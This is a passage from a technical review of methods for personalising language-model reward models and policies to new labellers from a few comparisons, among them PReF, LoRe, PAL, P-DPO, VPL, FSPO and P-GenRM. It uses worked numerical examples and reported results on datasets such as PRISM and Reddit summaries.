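| 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 75% | 0.51 | 62% |
| 4 of 4 | infinite | 100% | 1.04 | 74% |
| 40 of 40 | infinite | 100% | 2.65 | 93% |

PReF uses a penalty of this kind for newcomers. LoRe instead prevents infinite weights by requiring the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. Suppose LoRe has one base function for brevity and one for detail, and the short answer is 1 point ahead on brevity and 1 point behind on detail. If Lena's weight on brevity is a, the gap between the answers is a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. After she picks the short answer four times out of four, the best fit puts all her weight on brevity and predicts a 73% chance that she will pick it again. The fit would be the same after a single pick, or if she had picked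 the short answer three times out of four. The limit keeps the prediction moderate, but it doesn't make the prediction more moderate when there is less evidence.

### What the methods share and what they fit

LoRe takes an existing reward model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs K scores, and trains only that layer. Bose and colleagues tested it on labellers who were not in the training data.

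| Data | Unseen labellers | Support set | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, least varied tastes | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 20 people | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 people | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM results mainly show that LoRe works when its assumption is true. Each simulated labeller's preferences come from a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores, which is the form that LoRe fits. The pairs are also easy, because each compares the labeller's favourite of eight answers with their least favourite. The Reddit result comes from training on 100 comparisons per seen labeller. With 150, the pooled model improved to 64.3% and LoRe only to 66.7%, so LoRe lost much of its advantage.

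The PRISM result is the most striking, because a gain of ten points from about four comparisons per person would be very useful. But it may not be reliable. When a later team reran LoRe on PRISM, LoRe scored 63.1% for unseen labellers, slightly below that team's pooled model at 64.2%.

PReF needed only five comparisons from a new labeller to beat a standard reward model in tests where language models simulated the labellers. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried it with real people, choosing questions that would reveal as much as possible about each person's weights. Answers adapted to each person won 67% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. This result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from fitting each person's weights, because some of it could have come from steering the answers towards qualities that nearly everyone likes.

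Barreto and colleagues tested reward features on simulated labellers. They wrote 13 simple measures of an answer, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each labeller either liked or disliked each one, which allows 8,192 different labellers. The model was not given these measures and had to learn its own base functions from the comparisons. With 32 base functions and 10 comparisons from each of 500 unseen labellers, it predicted about 70% of their choices on new pairs.

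Barreto and colleagues also tried adapting an ordinary pooled reward model by refitting its last layer to the same 10 comparisons, but it did no better than the original model. They conclude that a model trained without labellers' IDs doesn't learn features that capture how people differ. Another explanation is that a last layer has far more than 32 weights, too many to fit from 10 comparisons. LoRe's results somewhat favour the second explanation, because its frozen layers also come from a pooled reward model, and it uses IDs only to learn which few combinations of those layers' features matter.

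The full version of their earlier bound again uses W, the variance of the loss within one labeller's comparisons, and B, the variance between labellers' average losses. For a model chosen in advance, with m labellers and n comparisons from each, the training loss differs from the loss in the whole population by at most

(1 / 3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss here runs from 0 to 1. Take the earlier values W = 0.09 and B = 0.01, and set δ to 0.05. A hundred labellers with ten comparisons each give a bound of 0.052. Unlimited comparisons from the same hundred people lower it only to 0.042, because their average may differ from the population's however well developers know them. A thousand labellers with ten comparisons each bring it down to 0.013.

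For a trained model, the bound also grows with the variety of models that training can choose from, but only through a logarithm. An adaptive model is more flexible than a pooled one, so it generally needs more data when everyone has the same preferences.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each labeller as a mixture of prototypes, typical sets of preferences learned from everyone's comparisons. In one version, each prototype is an ideal answer, a labeller's own ideal is a weighted average of the prototypes, and the labeller prefers whichever answer is closer to that ideal. Suppose answers differ only in length and the two prototypes are 20 words and 300 words. If Lena's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, her ideal is 104 words, so she prefers 50 words to 200. With equal weights, her ideal would be 160 words, and she would prefer 200. An ordinary score for brevity can't represent a preference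 for a middle length, because it always favours either the shortest answer or the longest.

As in LoRe, the weights must be zero or more and add up to 1. PAL therefore cannot represent the ideal of a newcomer who wants 500 words, and the closest it can get is 300. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to people outside the range of its prototypes, and suggest adding new prototypes over time.

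Their other version replaces distances with a weighted sum and, as Bose and colleagues point out, is a special case of the model LoRe uses. On Reddit summaries, it reached 91.6% accuracy for unseen labellers with 10 comparisons each, compared with 55.4% for ordinary DPO. However, the comparisons followed a fixed rule instead of people's real judgements, with one group of labellers always preferring the longer summary and the other always preferring the shorter one. With only two possible preferences and no errors, one comparison would be enough to identify a new labeller's group, so the test was easy with 10.

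Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse PAL does for newcomers than the best possible prototypes would if each newcomer's weights were known. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m),

where D is the number of features the underlying language model supplies, K the number of prototypes, N the number of training labellers and m the number of comparisons from each person. The second term contains K but not D, so a newcomer's support set needs to grow only with the number of prototypes. The first term is the cost of learning the shared part. With 1,000 features, N would have to be over a million to bring it below 1, so the bound explains why sharing helps but says little about the size of dataset a developer needs.

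P-DPO, proposed by Li and colleagues in 2024, applies the same idea inside the policy. Kirk and colleagues used it to train the personalised model in *PRISM-X*. Each labeller has an embedding, which takes up the space of ten words in front of the prompt and changes what the policy writes. The embedding is a weighted mixture of a few shared ones, so the labeller again contributes only a short list of weights. The training loss is

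α · (DPO loss with the labeller's embedding) + (1 − α) · (DPO loss with a generic embedding),

where α is between 0 and 1. The generic embedding learns what training labellers have in common, and the method uses it for anyone new.

P-DPO as described therefore makes no use of a newcomer's support set. This explains why it scored only 55.3% on unseen labellers in PAL's test, about the same as ordinary DPO, although it reached 91.0% on seen ones. PAL scored 36 points higher than P-DPO on unseen labellers, but it used ten comparisons from each of them, which P-DPO ignored. Developers could presumably fit a newcomer's weights in P-DPO while keeping everything else frozen. *PRISM-X* doesn't test this either, because its participants were all seen labellers.

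| Method | What labellers share | What a newcomer gets | What limits the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | Base reward functions | Fitted weights of either sign | Penalty on large weights |
| LoRe | Base reward functions | Fitted weights | Zero or more, adding up to 1 |
| Reward features | Base reward functions | Fitted weights of either sign | Small number of weights |
| PAL | Prototypes and a measure of similarity | Fitted weights | Zero or more, adding up to 1 |
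| P-DPO | Policy and a set of embeddings | The generic embedding | No fit |

### Learning where to start

Under the standard normal prior, the average labeller is indifferent to brevity. If most people like short answers, Lena's fit should start from a preference for brevity. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, which learns the starting weights w₀ from seen labellers.

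The method rehearses adaptation during training. It treats each seen labeller as if they were new and puts some of their comparisons into a support set. Starting from w₀, it takes one step down the gradient of the loss on that support set:

w = w₀ − (step size) × (gradient of the loss at w₀).

It then measures the loss of the adapted weights on the labeller's remaining comparisons, and adjusts both w₀ and the base functions to reduce this loss. Training therefore optimises w₀ to perform well after one step of adaptation, so it may differ from the weights that best suit the average labeller.

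In the one-weight example, the gradient after four picks of the short answer is −4σ(−w₀). With a step size of 0.25, starting at 0 gives a weight of 0.50 and a 62% predicted chance that Lena prefers the short answer. Starting at 1 gives 1.27 and 78%. Starting at −1 gives −0.27, so the model still predicts that she slightly prefers long answers, at 57%. One step can't move the weights far, so, like shrinkage, it keeps the weights of people with unusual tastes close to everyone else's.

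To help such people, Cai and colleagues give more weight in training to labellers whose choices the model still predicts badly after the step. They multiply a labeller's loss L by σ((L − τ)/γ), where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of labellers from the easier half, and γ sets how sharply the multiplier rises with the loss. With τ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, a labeller with a loss of 0.9 gets a multiplier of 0.65, and one with a loss of 0.4 gets 0.40. As with methods that minimise the largest training loss of any group, a high loss may only reflect careless choices, so the model may partly be fitting noise.

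Cai and colleagues tested the method on unseen labellers with two base functions. On PRISM, where each new labeller supplied half of their roughly six conversations, accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a pooled model. On Reddit summaries, with 50 comparisons from each new labeller, it was 69.0%, compared with 67.8%. Starting from a newer reward model raised accuracy to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit summaries, but that reward model was already slightly better before adaptation.

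These gains are small, and they shrank or disappeared when the researchers removed parts of the method. Without the emphasis on hard-to-predict labellers, accuracy on PRISM fell from 64.9% to 64.5%. When the researchers fitted each labeller's weights independently, without rehearsing adaptation, accuracy fell to 63.1%, which is worse than not adapting. With so few comparisons, a good starting point seems to matter more than having base functions.

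Emphasising hard cases had a similarly modest effect on the people it was meant to help. It raised average accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for the tenth of unseen PRISM labellers whose preferences the model predicted least accurately. These averages may be below 50% partly by chance, because selecting the lowest scores also selects people for whom the model happened to do badly on a few test comparisons. They don't necessarily mean that the model has learned the opposite of these labellers' preferences.

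Using more than two base functions brought no noticeable gain in these tests, whereas Barreto and colleagues needed 32 for their simulated labellers. Real people's tastes may vary in fewer ways than 13 independent likes and dislikes. PRISM and the Reddit data may also contain too few comparisons per person to reveal more variation.

Fitting from a well-chosen start still gives a single set of weights, with no measure of their uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a labeller's tastes by a normal distribution. A neural network turns each comparison in the support set into an estimate with its own variance, and estimates with lower variance count for more. If one comparison suggests a value of 1 with a variance of 1, and another suggests 0 with a variance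 of 4, the combined estimate is 0.8 with a variance of 0.8. Each base function also has a distribution, and the functions whose distributions are closest to the labeller's get the largest weights. Adaptation then takes a single pass through the network, with no fitting.

The method also makes less confident predictions when the base functions disagree about a pair. Suppose a labeller gives equal weight to two base functions. One scores answer A 3 points above answer B, and the other scores it 1 point below. The average gap is 1, and the usual formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. The corrected formula is σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)), where μ is the average gap and s² the variance between the base functions. With μ = 1 and s² = 4, it gives 65%. The lower confidence is sensible if the labeller might be either of two types. But someone who wants a balance of both qualities has the same weights,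 and the formula lowers the model's confidence about them without good reason. Lee and colleagues report higher accuracy than LoRe, PReF and PAL on PersonalLLM, Reddit summaries and PRISM, for both seen and unseen labellers.

### Tastes the training labellers must cover

A newcomer's weights can express only the tastes that the base functions cover, and the base functions come from the training labellers. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, studies how varied those labellers have to be, assuming that everyone's preferences follow the weighted-sum model and that each labeller has a clear favourite answer to every prompt. The paper measures regret, which is how far the model's top answer falls below the labeller's favourite on the labeller's own score.

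His condition is that the labellers' weights must together span every direction in the space of base scores that could change someone's best answer. A direction is any combination of base scores, such as correctness minus warmth, and it is uncovered if the weighted sum along it is zero for every labeller. A simple check is to average w wᵀ over labellers. If the resulting K-by-K matrix has full rank, the labellers cover every direction.

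Kang proves that when the condition holds, a simple method that repeatedly refits the model and uses the current best guess has bounded total regret, however long it runs. Kang also proves that when the condition fails, total regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds for a broad class of methods.

Suppose every training labeller values warmth exactly as much as correctness. Their comparisons then reveal only the sum of the two scores, because raising an answer's correctness score by a point and lowering its warmth score by a point would change nobody's choices. This can be a problem for a new labeller such as Lena, who values correctness but finds a warm tone irritating, so her score is correctness minus warmth.

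| Answer | Correctness | Warmth | Sum, which the model learns | Lena's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Lena's preference for A over B requires a negative weight on the sum, but her preference for C over D requires a positive one. No weight fits both choices, and collecting more comparisons from her would not help.

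Agreement about tone does not cause this by itself. If some labellers valued correctness twice as much as warmth and others valued the two equally, they would all like warmth, but the differences in their choices would let the model learn a separate score for each quality. It could then give Lena a negative weight on warmth. If nobody gave warmth any weight, the comparisons would contain no information about it, so they would not train the model to score it.

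Kang's theorem covers only a fixed set of labellers, but the diversity condition arguably matters more for new ones. Its importance for labellers already in the data is less clear, since his guarantee for training on a fixed dataset doesn't assume diversity. That makes sense, because changing base scores in a direction to which none of these labellers gives weight can't change their scores or their best answers.

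The simulations are inconclusive. In the main one, regret levelled off as predicted over 400,000 rounds with ten simulated labellers and ten base functions. But Kang ran it only on a case where the diversity condition held, so it doesn't show what happens when the condition fails. The model also received about 40,000 comparisons per labeller, far more than any newcomer would provide.

### Turning weights into answers

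Once developers have fitted Lena's weights, the easiest way to get answers that suit her is to have the policy write several, score each with w · φ, and show her the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-n sampling. Computing the base scores takes the most compute, but they don't depend on who is asking. With the three painkiller answers in the earlier table, the same base scores lead to the short answer for Ruth and the long one for Omar.

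Barreto and colleagues tested this with up to 40 answers per prompt, written by two language models. They adapted the model to each of 500 simulated labellers using 30 comparisons, then judged the selected answers by the labellers' true scoring rules. The adapted model's choice beat the pooled model's more often than it lost, and its advantage grew with the number of answers available. Such tests are harder with real labellers, who can't supply a scoring rule. Bose and colleagues note that existing datasets don't record what their labellers would think of newly written answers, and that AI judges tend to favour majority tastes.

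Best-of-n can only choose from what the policy happens to write. If all 40 answers are long, Ruth gets a long one. Bose and colleagues therefore suggest training a separate policy for each base function and mixing them when someone asks a question. The formula for the best policy under a drift penalty shows why this can work. Suppose policy π_k is the best policy for base function k, and the labeller's weights add up to 1. The best policy for that labeller then gives each answer a probability proportional to

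π_1(y)^(w_1) · π_2(y)^(w_2) · … · π_K(y)^(w_K).

Suppose a brevity policy gives the short painkiller answer 90% of the time, a detail policy gives it 10% of the time, and both give the long answer otherwise. For a labeller with a weight of 0.75 on brevity and 0.25 on detail, the normalized geometric mixture of the two policies gives the short answer 75% of the time. Only the weights change between labellers, so K policies are enough for any number of them. Because a program can't list every possible answer, it mixes the probabilities one word at a time, which only approximates the formula.

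PReF also changes the answers as the model writes them, without retraining it. P-DPO doesn't need this step because the labeller's embedding is already part of the policy's input.

In all of these methods, errors in the fitted weights affect which answer is chosen. If four comparisons lead the model to put all of Lena's weight on brevity, the highest-scoring of 40 answers is the shortest one, even if it leaves out the dose. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add their own base functions for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. If developers also fix the weights on those functions, a newcomer's few picks can change the style of the chosen answer without causing a dangerous one to be chosen.

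## Adapting by reading the new labeller's examples

A model can also adapt to Lena without fitting any weights for her. Developers give it her support set along with the answers it has to score, so its scores depend on her examples while its parameters stay the same for everyone. For this to work, the model must already have learned from other labellers how a few of a person's picks relate to their next one.

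### Training on many small tasks

Developers turn the comparisons of seen labellers into a long series of small prediction tasks. Each task has four steps.

1. Pick one labeller at random.
2. Pick some of that labeller's comparisons as a support set S.
3. Pick another comparison by the same labeller and hide the choice.
4. Predict the choice from S and the two answers, then adjust the model to reduce −log σ(r(winner; S) − r(loser; S)).

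Here r(y; S) is a score for answer y that depends on the support set S. Researchers call this meta-learning because each task is a small learning problem. Meta Reward Modeling, described earlier, similarly trains a model to adapt, but it still takes a gradient step for each labeller.

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance of A equals the share of A picks among all the training labellers who could have produced the same support set. A well-trained model therefore accounts for how common each taste is, although nobody gives it those proportions. In the earlier example, Lena picked the short answer to four medical questions, which gave a 90% chance that she liked short answers in general. If people who like short answers only for medical questions want long ones elsewhere, the best prediction is a 74% chance that she picks the short answer to a question about tax.

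### Turning the examples into numbers

Zhao and colleagues designed Group Preference Optimization (GPO) to predict how a group answers survey questions. A language model converts each question and answer option into a list of numbers, and GPO attaches the share of the group that chose the option. A separate transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes these lists as input, with a zero in place of the share for each option it has to predict. The order of the examples doesn't affect the predictions, and each prediction can use the examples but not the other predictions.

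GPO was trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of 22 US demographic groups and tested on the rest. Its predicted answer distributions scored 7.1% higher for similarity to the real ones than those of the runner-up, a language model fine-tuned to read the same examples as text. On 14 countries, GPO beat the second-best method by 8.4%. The US test is easier than it looks because its groups overlap, while the countries don't. Every US respondent has an income, a race and a political ideology, so an unseen group contains many people whose answers were already counted in the training groups.

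Variational preference learning (VPL) applies the idea to comparisons and also records uncertainty. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, assume that a hidden list of numbers z describes each labeller's tastes. An encoder network turns the support set into a normal distribution over z, and a reward model scores answers using their text and a value of z drawn from that distribution. Training minimises the average of

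−log σ(r(winner, z) − r(loser, z)) + KL(q(z | S) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed starting distribution. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p. If z is a single number and p is a standard normal, this term equals ½(μ² + s² − 1 − log s²), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of q. Placing Lena at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs 2.3, while placing her at 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.9 costs only 0.09. Training therefore favours a narrow distribution only when it improves the predictions enough to make up for the cost.

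Comparisons don't determine the scale of a labeller's scores, and Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced scores on very different scales. In tests on simulated robots, they replaced each option's score with its average predicted chance of beating the other options in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and works much like a Borda count for one labeller.

For text, the researchers simulated labellers who judged answers only by UltraFeedback's ratings for one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With GPT-2, a small language model, VPL was 74.8% accurate for two types of labeller, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the types agreed, so the pooled model was unlikely to do much better than 50%. VPL still beat the pooled model when they reversed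 a quarter of the picks in the support sets. It matched the pooled model when they reversed half, because the picks then contain no information about the labeller.

The support sets came from a fixed pool of 100 pairs, or 16 in a test with the larger model Llama 2. An encoder could do well by memorising what each choice in the pool indicates about a labeller. The results therefore don't show that VPL can interpret comparisons from outside the pool, and Poddar and colleagues list the fixed pool as a limitation.

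Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, use a neural process, a design that accepts any number of examples. One network, h₁, encodes each comparison separately. The model averages the results, and a second network, h₂, turns the average into z:

z = h₂((h₁(comparison 1) + … + h₁(comparison n)) / n).

A third network scores each answer from its text and z, which is now a single point instead of a distribution. In a first test with numbers in place of texts, accuracy rose from 75.2% with no examples to 88.2% with three and 97.2% with ten. An average doesn't record how many encodings went into it, so ten copies of one comparison would give the same z as one copy. The version for text sums the encodings instead, which preserves this information.

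On UltraFeedback, half of the simulated labellers always chose the more helpful answer and half the more honest one, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which the two groups disagreed. A pooled reward model scored 50%. With ten comparisons from each labeller, the neural process nearly matched reward models trained separately for each group.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the method to a policy, the two-billion-parameter Gemma. Each attention block, a repeated part of the network, produces a list of numbers o, which the method changes to

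γ(z) · o + β(z),

where γ and β are learned functions of z. Lena's comparisons can therefore change what the policy writes without any retraining. The researchers trained it with the DPO loss and found similar gains in accuracy, but they measured only how the policy ranked existing answers, not whether it wrote better ones.

### Reading the comparisons as text

A language model can also read the comparisons directly. In few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), which Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, propose, the prompt contains the labeller's past comparisons followed by the new question. They train the policy with DPO or a related loss called IPO,

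loss = (h − 1/(2β))²,

where h is how much more the policy has raised the log probability of the winner than that of the loser, compared with the starting model. DPO always rewards a wider gap, whereas IPO aims for a fixed one.

The researchers needed many labellers with many comparisons each, so they had language models invent the labellers. Their data contain over a million comparisons, and the largest set has 1,500 invented people, each with a written description. A language model judged every pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the researchers discarded judgements that changed with the order. If a description didn't settle a choice, the model picked an answer at random and added a sentence to the description to justify it.

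This made the invented labellers far more consistent. The average entropy of their choices, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13. If every pair were equally predictable, their choices would have gone from a 66–34 split to about 97–3. Someone who splits 97–3 repeats their choice 94% of the time, but the people in the three-day test described earlier repeated theirs only 68% of the time. A model trained on such labellers may therefore rely too heavily on a real person's four picks.

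FSPO can also write a description of the labeller before it answers. The researchers trained this step on pairs of descriptions, where the winner was the one closer to the invented person's true description. They tested the method on new invented people and new questions. An AI judge compared each model's answers with those of the untrained three-billion-parameter Llama.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
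|---|---|
| Past comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Ordinary IPO training | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| True description in the prompt, no training | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO with 50 real people. Each participant judged some pairs of answers, and FSPO used these comparisons to answer 11 further questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the untrained model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model trained only to imitate a varied set of answers 72.3% of the time.

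This is good evidence that real people like the answers of a model trained on invented people. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reading their comparisons. In the AI-judged test, a model with ordinary IPO training beat the untrained model 72.4% of the time, and the participants never compared FSPO with such a model. Giving FSPO another participant's comparisons would have been an even more direct test. The questions were also limited to harmless requests for recommendations, so the study provides little evidence about disagreements over values.

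*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the examples into written criteria. The model reads some of a person's past choices and the new question, describes what that person probably wants in this situation, lists weighted criteria, and scores each answer against them. For Ruth, it might give brevity a large weight on a question about painkillers and a smaller one on a question about her father's care.

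P-GenRM's training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, after the researchers filter out unsuitable ones. Reinforcement learning then gives it 1 point for scoring the person's preferred answer higher, and up to half a point if an AI judge finds that its criteria cover the person's stated or inferred wishes. The last stage adds more hard cases and rewards only the correct choice.

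When the model is in use, it can write several sets of criteria for the same person and average the scores. It can also use scores for similar people. The researchers sorted the written preferences into 50 clusters, so the model can find a newcomer's cluster, choose the most similar people in it, and score the answers as if for each of them. The final score adds the average of the person's own scores to the average of the scores for similar people.

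On a version of PRISM filtered for personal differences, one evaluation gave 65.3% accuracy. Sixteen evaluations for the same person gave 66.7%, and adding eight for similar people raised this to 68.1%. The eight for similar people alone gave 57.7%, and sixteen of each gave 64.6%, which is worse than a single evaluation. Evaluations for similar people seem useful as a supplement, but only if those people are similar enough.

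### Prompting a model without training it

Developers can skip the special training and put information about Lena in the prompt of an existing language model. This might be a profile she wrote, her demographics, a summary of her past choices, or the past comparisons that most resemble the new question. This approach takes little preparation, and Lena can read and correct a written profile. A profile can also include wishes that her four comparisons would never have revealed. But the model interprets the profile using associations from its general training, which may not match how people with such profiles choose.

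In a small PRISM test by Zhang and colleagues, o3 predicted people's choices with different kinds of information in its prompt.

| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| Self-description | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| Importance ratings for qualities such as fluency | 63.6% |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0% |
| Stated wishes about how an AI should behave | 64.2% |
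| Inferred persona, ratings and stated wishes together | 66.2% |

Each kind of information helped by less than two points. The test used only 15% of the dataset, so small differences between the rows may be due to chance.

Prompting with examples has given mixed results. In survey tests by Zhao and colleagues, adding a group's answers to the prompt made two models from 2023 worse at predicting the group's other answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompt's format was too unlike the models' training text. On the filtered version of PRISM, adding past choices to the prompt raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama from 52.0% to 56.2%. Accuracy was 54.7% with SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues that uses those choices to write a fixed persona, and 58.3% when the model wrote a persona and criteria for each new question, as in P-GenRM.

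Results with the same instructions give a rough estimate of how much training helps. After the first stage, in which P-GenRM learns to imitate o3's evaluations, its accuracy on PRISM was 57.1%, no better than prompting. Reinforcement learning raised it to 63.8%, and the final stage raised it to 65.3%. But o3, a stronger model, came close with the instructions alone, at 63.9%.

### Two examples with two explanations

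Suppose Lena judges two pairs of answers and both times picks the shorter, less technical one. She may like brevity or dislike jargon. The model then has to predict her choice between a short technical answer and a long plain one.

Suppose 70% of the training labellers like brevity, 30% like plain language, and everyone follows their taste 80% of the time. Both tastes explain Lena's two picks equally well, so the chances are still 70% and 30%. The best prediction is that she picks the short technical answer with probability

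0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

A fitted model with one weight for brevity and one for plain language, and the same prior on both, would give them equal values and predict 50%.

At best, GPO and the neural process produce the 62%. That is correct for one choice, but they would produce the same number for someone known to pick the short answer 62% of the time. The difference matters when Lena faces two such choices. She picks the short answer both times with probability 0.7 × 0.8² + 0.3 × 0.2², or 46%. Treating the choices as independent, as GPO does, gives 0.62², or 38%. Zhao and colleagues tried versions without this assumption and saw no noticeable improvement, perhaps because 15 group averages leave less ambiguity about preferences than two picks do.

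VPL can represent uncertainty about Lena herself. Suppose z is 1 for people who like brevity and −1 for people who like plain language. A normal distribution matching the mean and variance of Lena's possible values has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.92. It can't have separate peaks at 1 and −1, so it gives a lot of weight to values near 0 that describe nobody. But its width still reflects the model's uncertainty, and different draws of z favour different answers. If Lena then picks the short technical answer, the probability that she likes brevity rises to 90%, and the standard deviation should fall to 0.59.

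In FSPO, training aims for a smaller gap when the labeller's preference is uncertain. If a share p of the matching labellers pick an answer, the IPO loss is lowest when the gap is 2p − 1 times its full size. With β = 0.1, the full gap is 5, and a 62% share gives a gap of 1.2. The odds of the short answer over the long one are then 3.3 times what they were in the starting model, compared with 148 times if everyone had picked the short answer. If the policy first writes a description saying that Lena likes brief answers, it may then give little weight to the other explanation, unless developers sample several descriptions.

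P-GenRM's uncertainty shows in the criteria it writes. If it writes sixteen sets, perhaps eleven would stress brevity and five plain language, and a person could read them and notice the split. But its training doesn't encourage an accurate split. The average reward for correct choices is highest if all sixteen sets favour the more common explanation, so the sets may agree more than the evidence justifies. A model without this training may also produce a split, but the proportions would come from its general training, not from how these labellers choose.

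Kobalczyk and colleagues calculated how often a single comparison is ambiguous in this way. Suppose half of all labellers choose the more helpful answer, half choose the more honest one, and nobody makes mistakes. A comparison identifies the labeller's type only if the more helpful answer is the less honest one. Otherwise the best guess is a coin toss. If the two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the guess is wrong with probability

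1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

With one comparison, the error is 0% when ρ = −1, 25% when the scores are unrelated, 37% when ρ = 0.7, and 50% when ρ = 1. With n independent comparisons, the error is ½ · (½ + arcsin(ρ)/π)ⁿ. At a correlation of 0.7, four comparisons leave an error of 16% and ten leave 3%. Real labellers make mistakes, so they would need to supply more comparisons to reach the same error.

Ambiguous pairs also make the model harder to train. In the test with helpful and honest answers, Kobalczyk and colleagues varied the share of training pairs on which the two types disagreed. The model trained with 50% such pairs was significantly less accurate than those trained with 75% or 100%. Labellers in real datasets often agree, so results from data containing only disagreements probably overstate how well these methods would work in practice.

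### Longer support sets and their cost

Methods that turn comparisons into numbers need little computation to use. The neural process encodes each comparison once, and developers can store the resulting z (256 numbers in the text version) and reuse it for every answer. GPO represents each example as a single item in its input, however long the text. The competing method that read examples as text took about 4.7 times as long to train.

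FSPO needs the full text of the labeller's comparisons in its prompt for each new question. If a question has 20 words and each answer has 200, four comparisons add 1,680 words to the prompt and forty add 16,800. Singh and colleagues kept many of the answers in their training data short for this reason. P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning, and its best setting requires 24 evaluations to judge one pair. Zhang and colleagues report that the extra evaluations add only limited time because the model can run them in parallel.

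More examples usually help, at least up to the numbers tested. On a review-writing task, increasing the number of comparisons from four to eight raised FSPO's win rate against the untrained model from 78.4% to 80.4% for types of labeller seen in training, and from 71.3% to 73.6% for labellers whose tastes fell between those types. The win rate for prompting without training rose from 66.6% to 69.1% for the first group but fell from 61.9% to 59.1% for the second.

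The neural process can accept any number of comparisons, but it was trained with at most ten at a time, or six for the policy, so it may not make good use of a hundred. Fitted weights have an advantage because the fit works the same way for any number of comparisons.

### Labellers unlike those in training

Suppose every training labeller who likes short answers also likes a blunt tone, but Lena likes short answers and a warm tone. A model that has learned this link will predict from her short picks that she wants bluntness. If she also picks warm answers, her support set resembles nothing in the training data, and the model's predictions could be poor in ways that are hard to foresee. Fitting weights at least searches for the values that best explain her picks, while a model that only reads her picks never checks whether its scores agree with them. Developers could add this check by hiding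 each pick in turn and predicting it from the others, although four picks would make this a weak test.

Most of the experiments test new labellers who resemble the training labellers. In the main-text tests of VPL and the neural process, new labellers belong to the same two, three or four types as the training labellers. Kobalczyk and colleagues also simulated labellers who mixed helpfulness and honesty in any proportion. Accuracy improved with more examples across the whole range, but the training labellers covered that range too. GPO did better when Zhao and colleagues trained it on more groups, which suggests that variety in the training data matters.

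On the review task, FSPO was given eight comparisons and a written description, and its win rate was 92.3% for types of labeller seen in training and 84.6% for types that fell between those. Tastes outside the training range would presumably be harder still.

P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM varied from 58% to 75% across its 50 clusters of people. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on LaMP-QA, a set of questions with user profiles that was not in its training data, using only short histories. P-GenRM ranked answers written by six language models, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the reference rankings, compared with 0.52 for the untrained eight-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 for Qwen3-235B, a much larger untrained model. Three AI models produced the reference rankings from lists of what each user was looking for, so the test doesn't show whether the users would have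 agreed.

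## Choosing which comparisons to ask for and using unlabelled answers

The methods so far take Lena's four comparisons as given. Developers can get more from a small number of judgements by choosing which pairs she sees, or by training on answers that nobody has judged. Both approaches rely on a model's early estimates, so errors in those estimates can distort what the model learns next.

### What makes a comparison informative

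Suppose a reward model has two base functions, brevity and warmth, and a standard normal prior on Lena's weight for each. In each of her four pairs, the shorter answer scored 1 point higher on brevity and the same on warmth, and she picked it. Her estimated weight on brevity is now 1.04, as in the earlier example, but her choices give no information about her weight on warmth.

A new comparison in which the answers differ by d on one base function adds about

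p(1 − p) · d²

to the precision of that weight, where p is the predicted chance that she picks a given answer and precision is 1 divided by the variance. Her four picks have raised the precision for brevity from 1 to 1.77, which lowers the variance to 0.56. Developers could now ask about brevity again or ask about warmth.

| Next pair | Predicted chance of one pick | Variance before | Variance after |
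|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point apart on brevity | 74% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 1 point apart on warmth | 50% | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The question about warmth removes more than three times as much uncertainty, because its outcome is harder to predict and the answers differ in a direction where the model's estimate is still uncertain. A question needs both properties to remove much uncertainty. If the two answers were only 0.1 points apart on warmth, either outcome would still be equally likely, but the variance would fall only from 1 to 0.998. If the warmer answer also contained a dangerous dose that put it 5 points behind, Lena would almost certainly reject it whatever she thinks of warmth, and the variance would fall only to 0.993.

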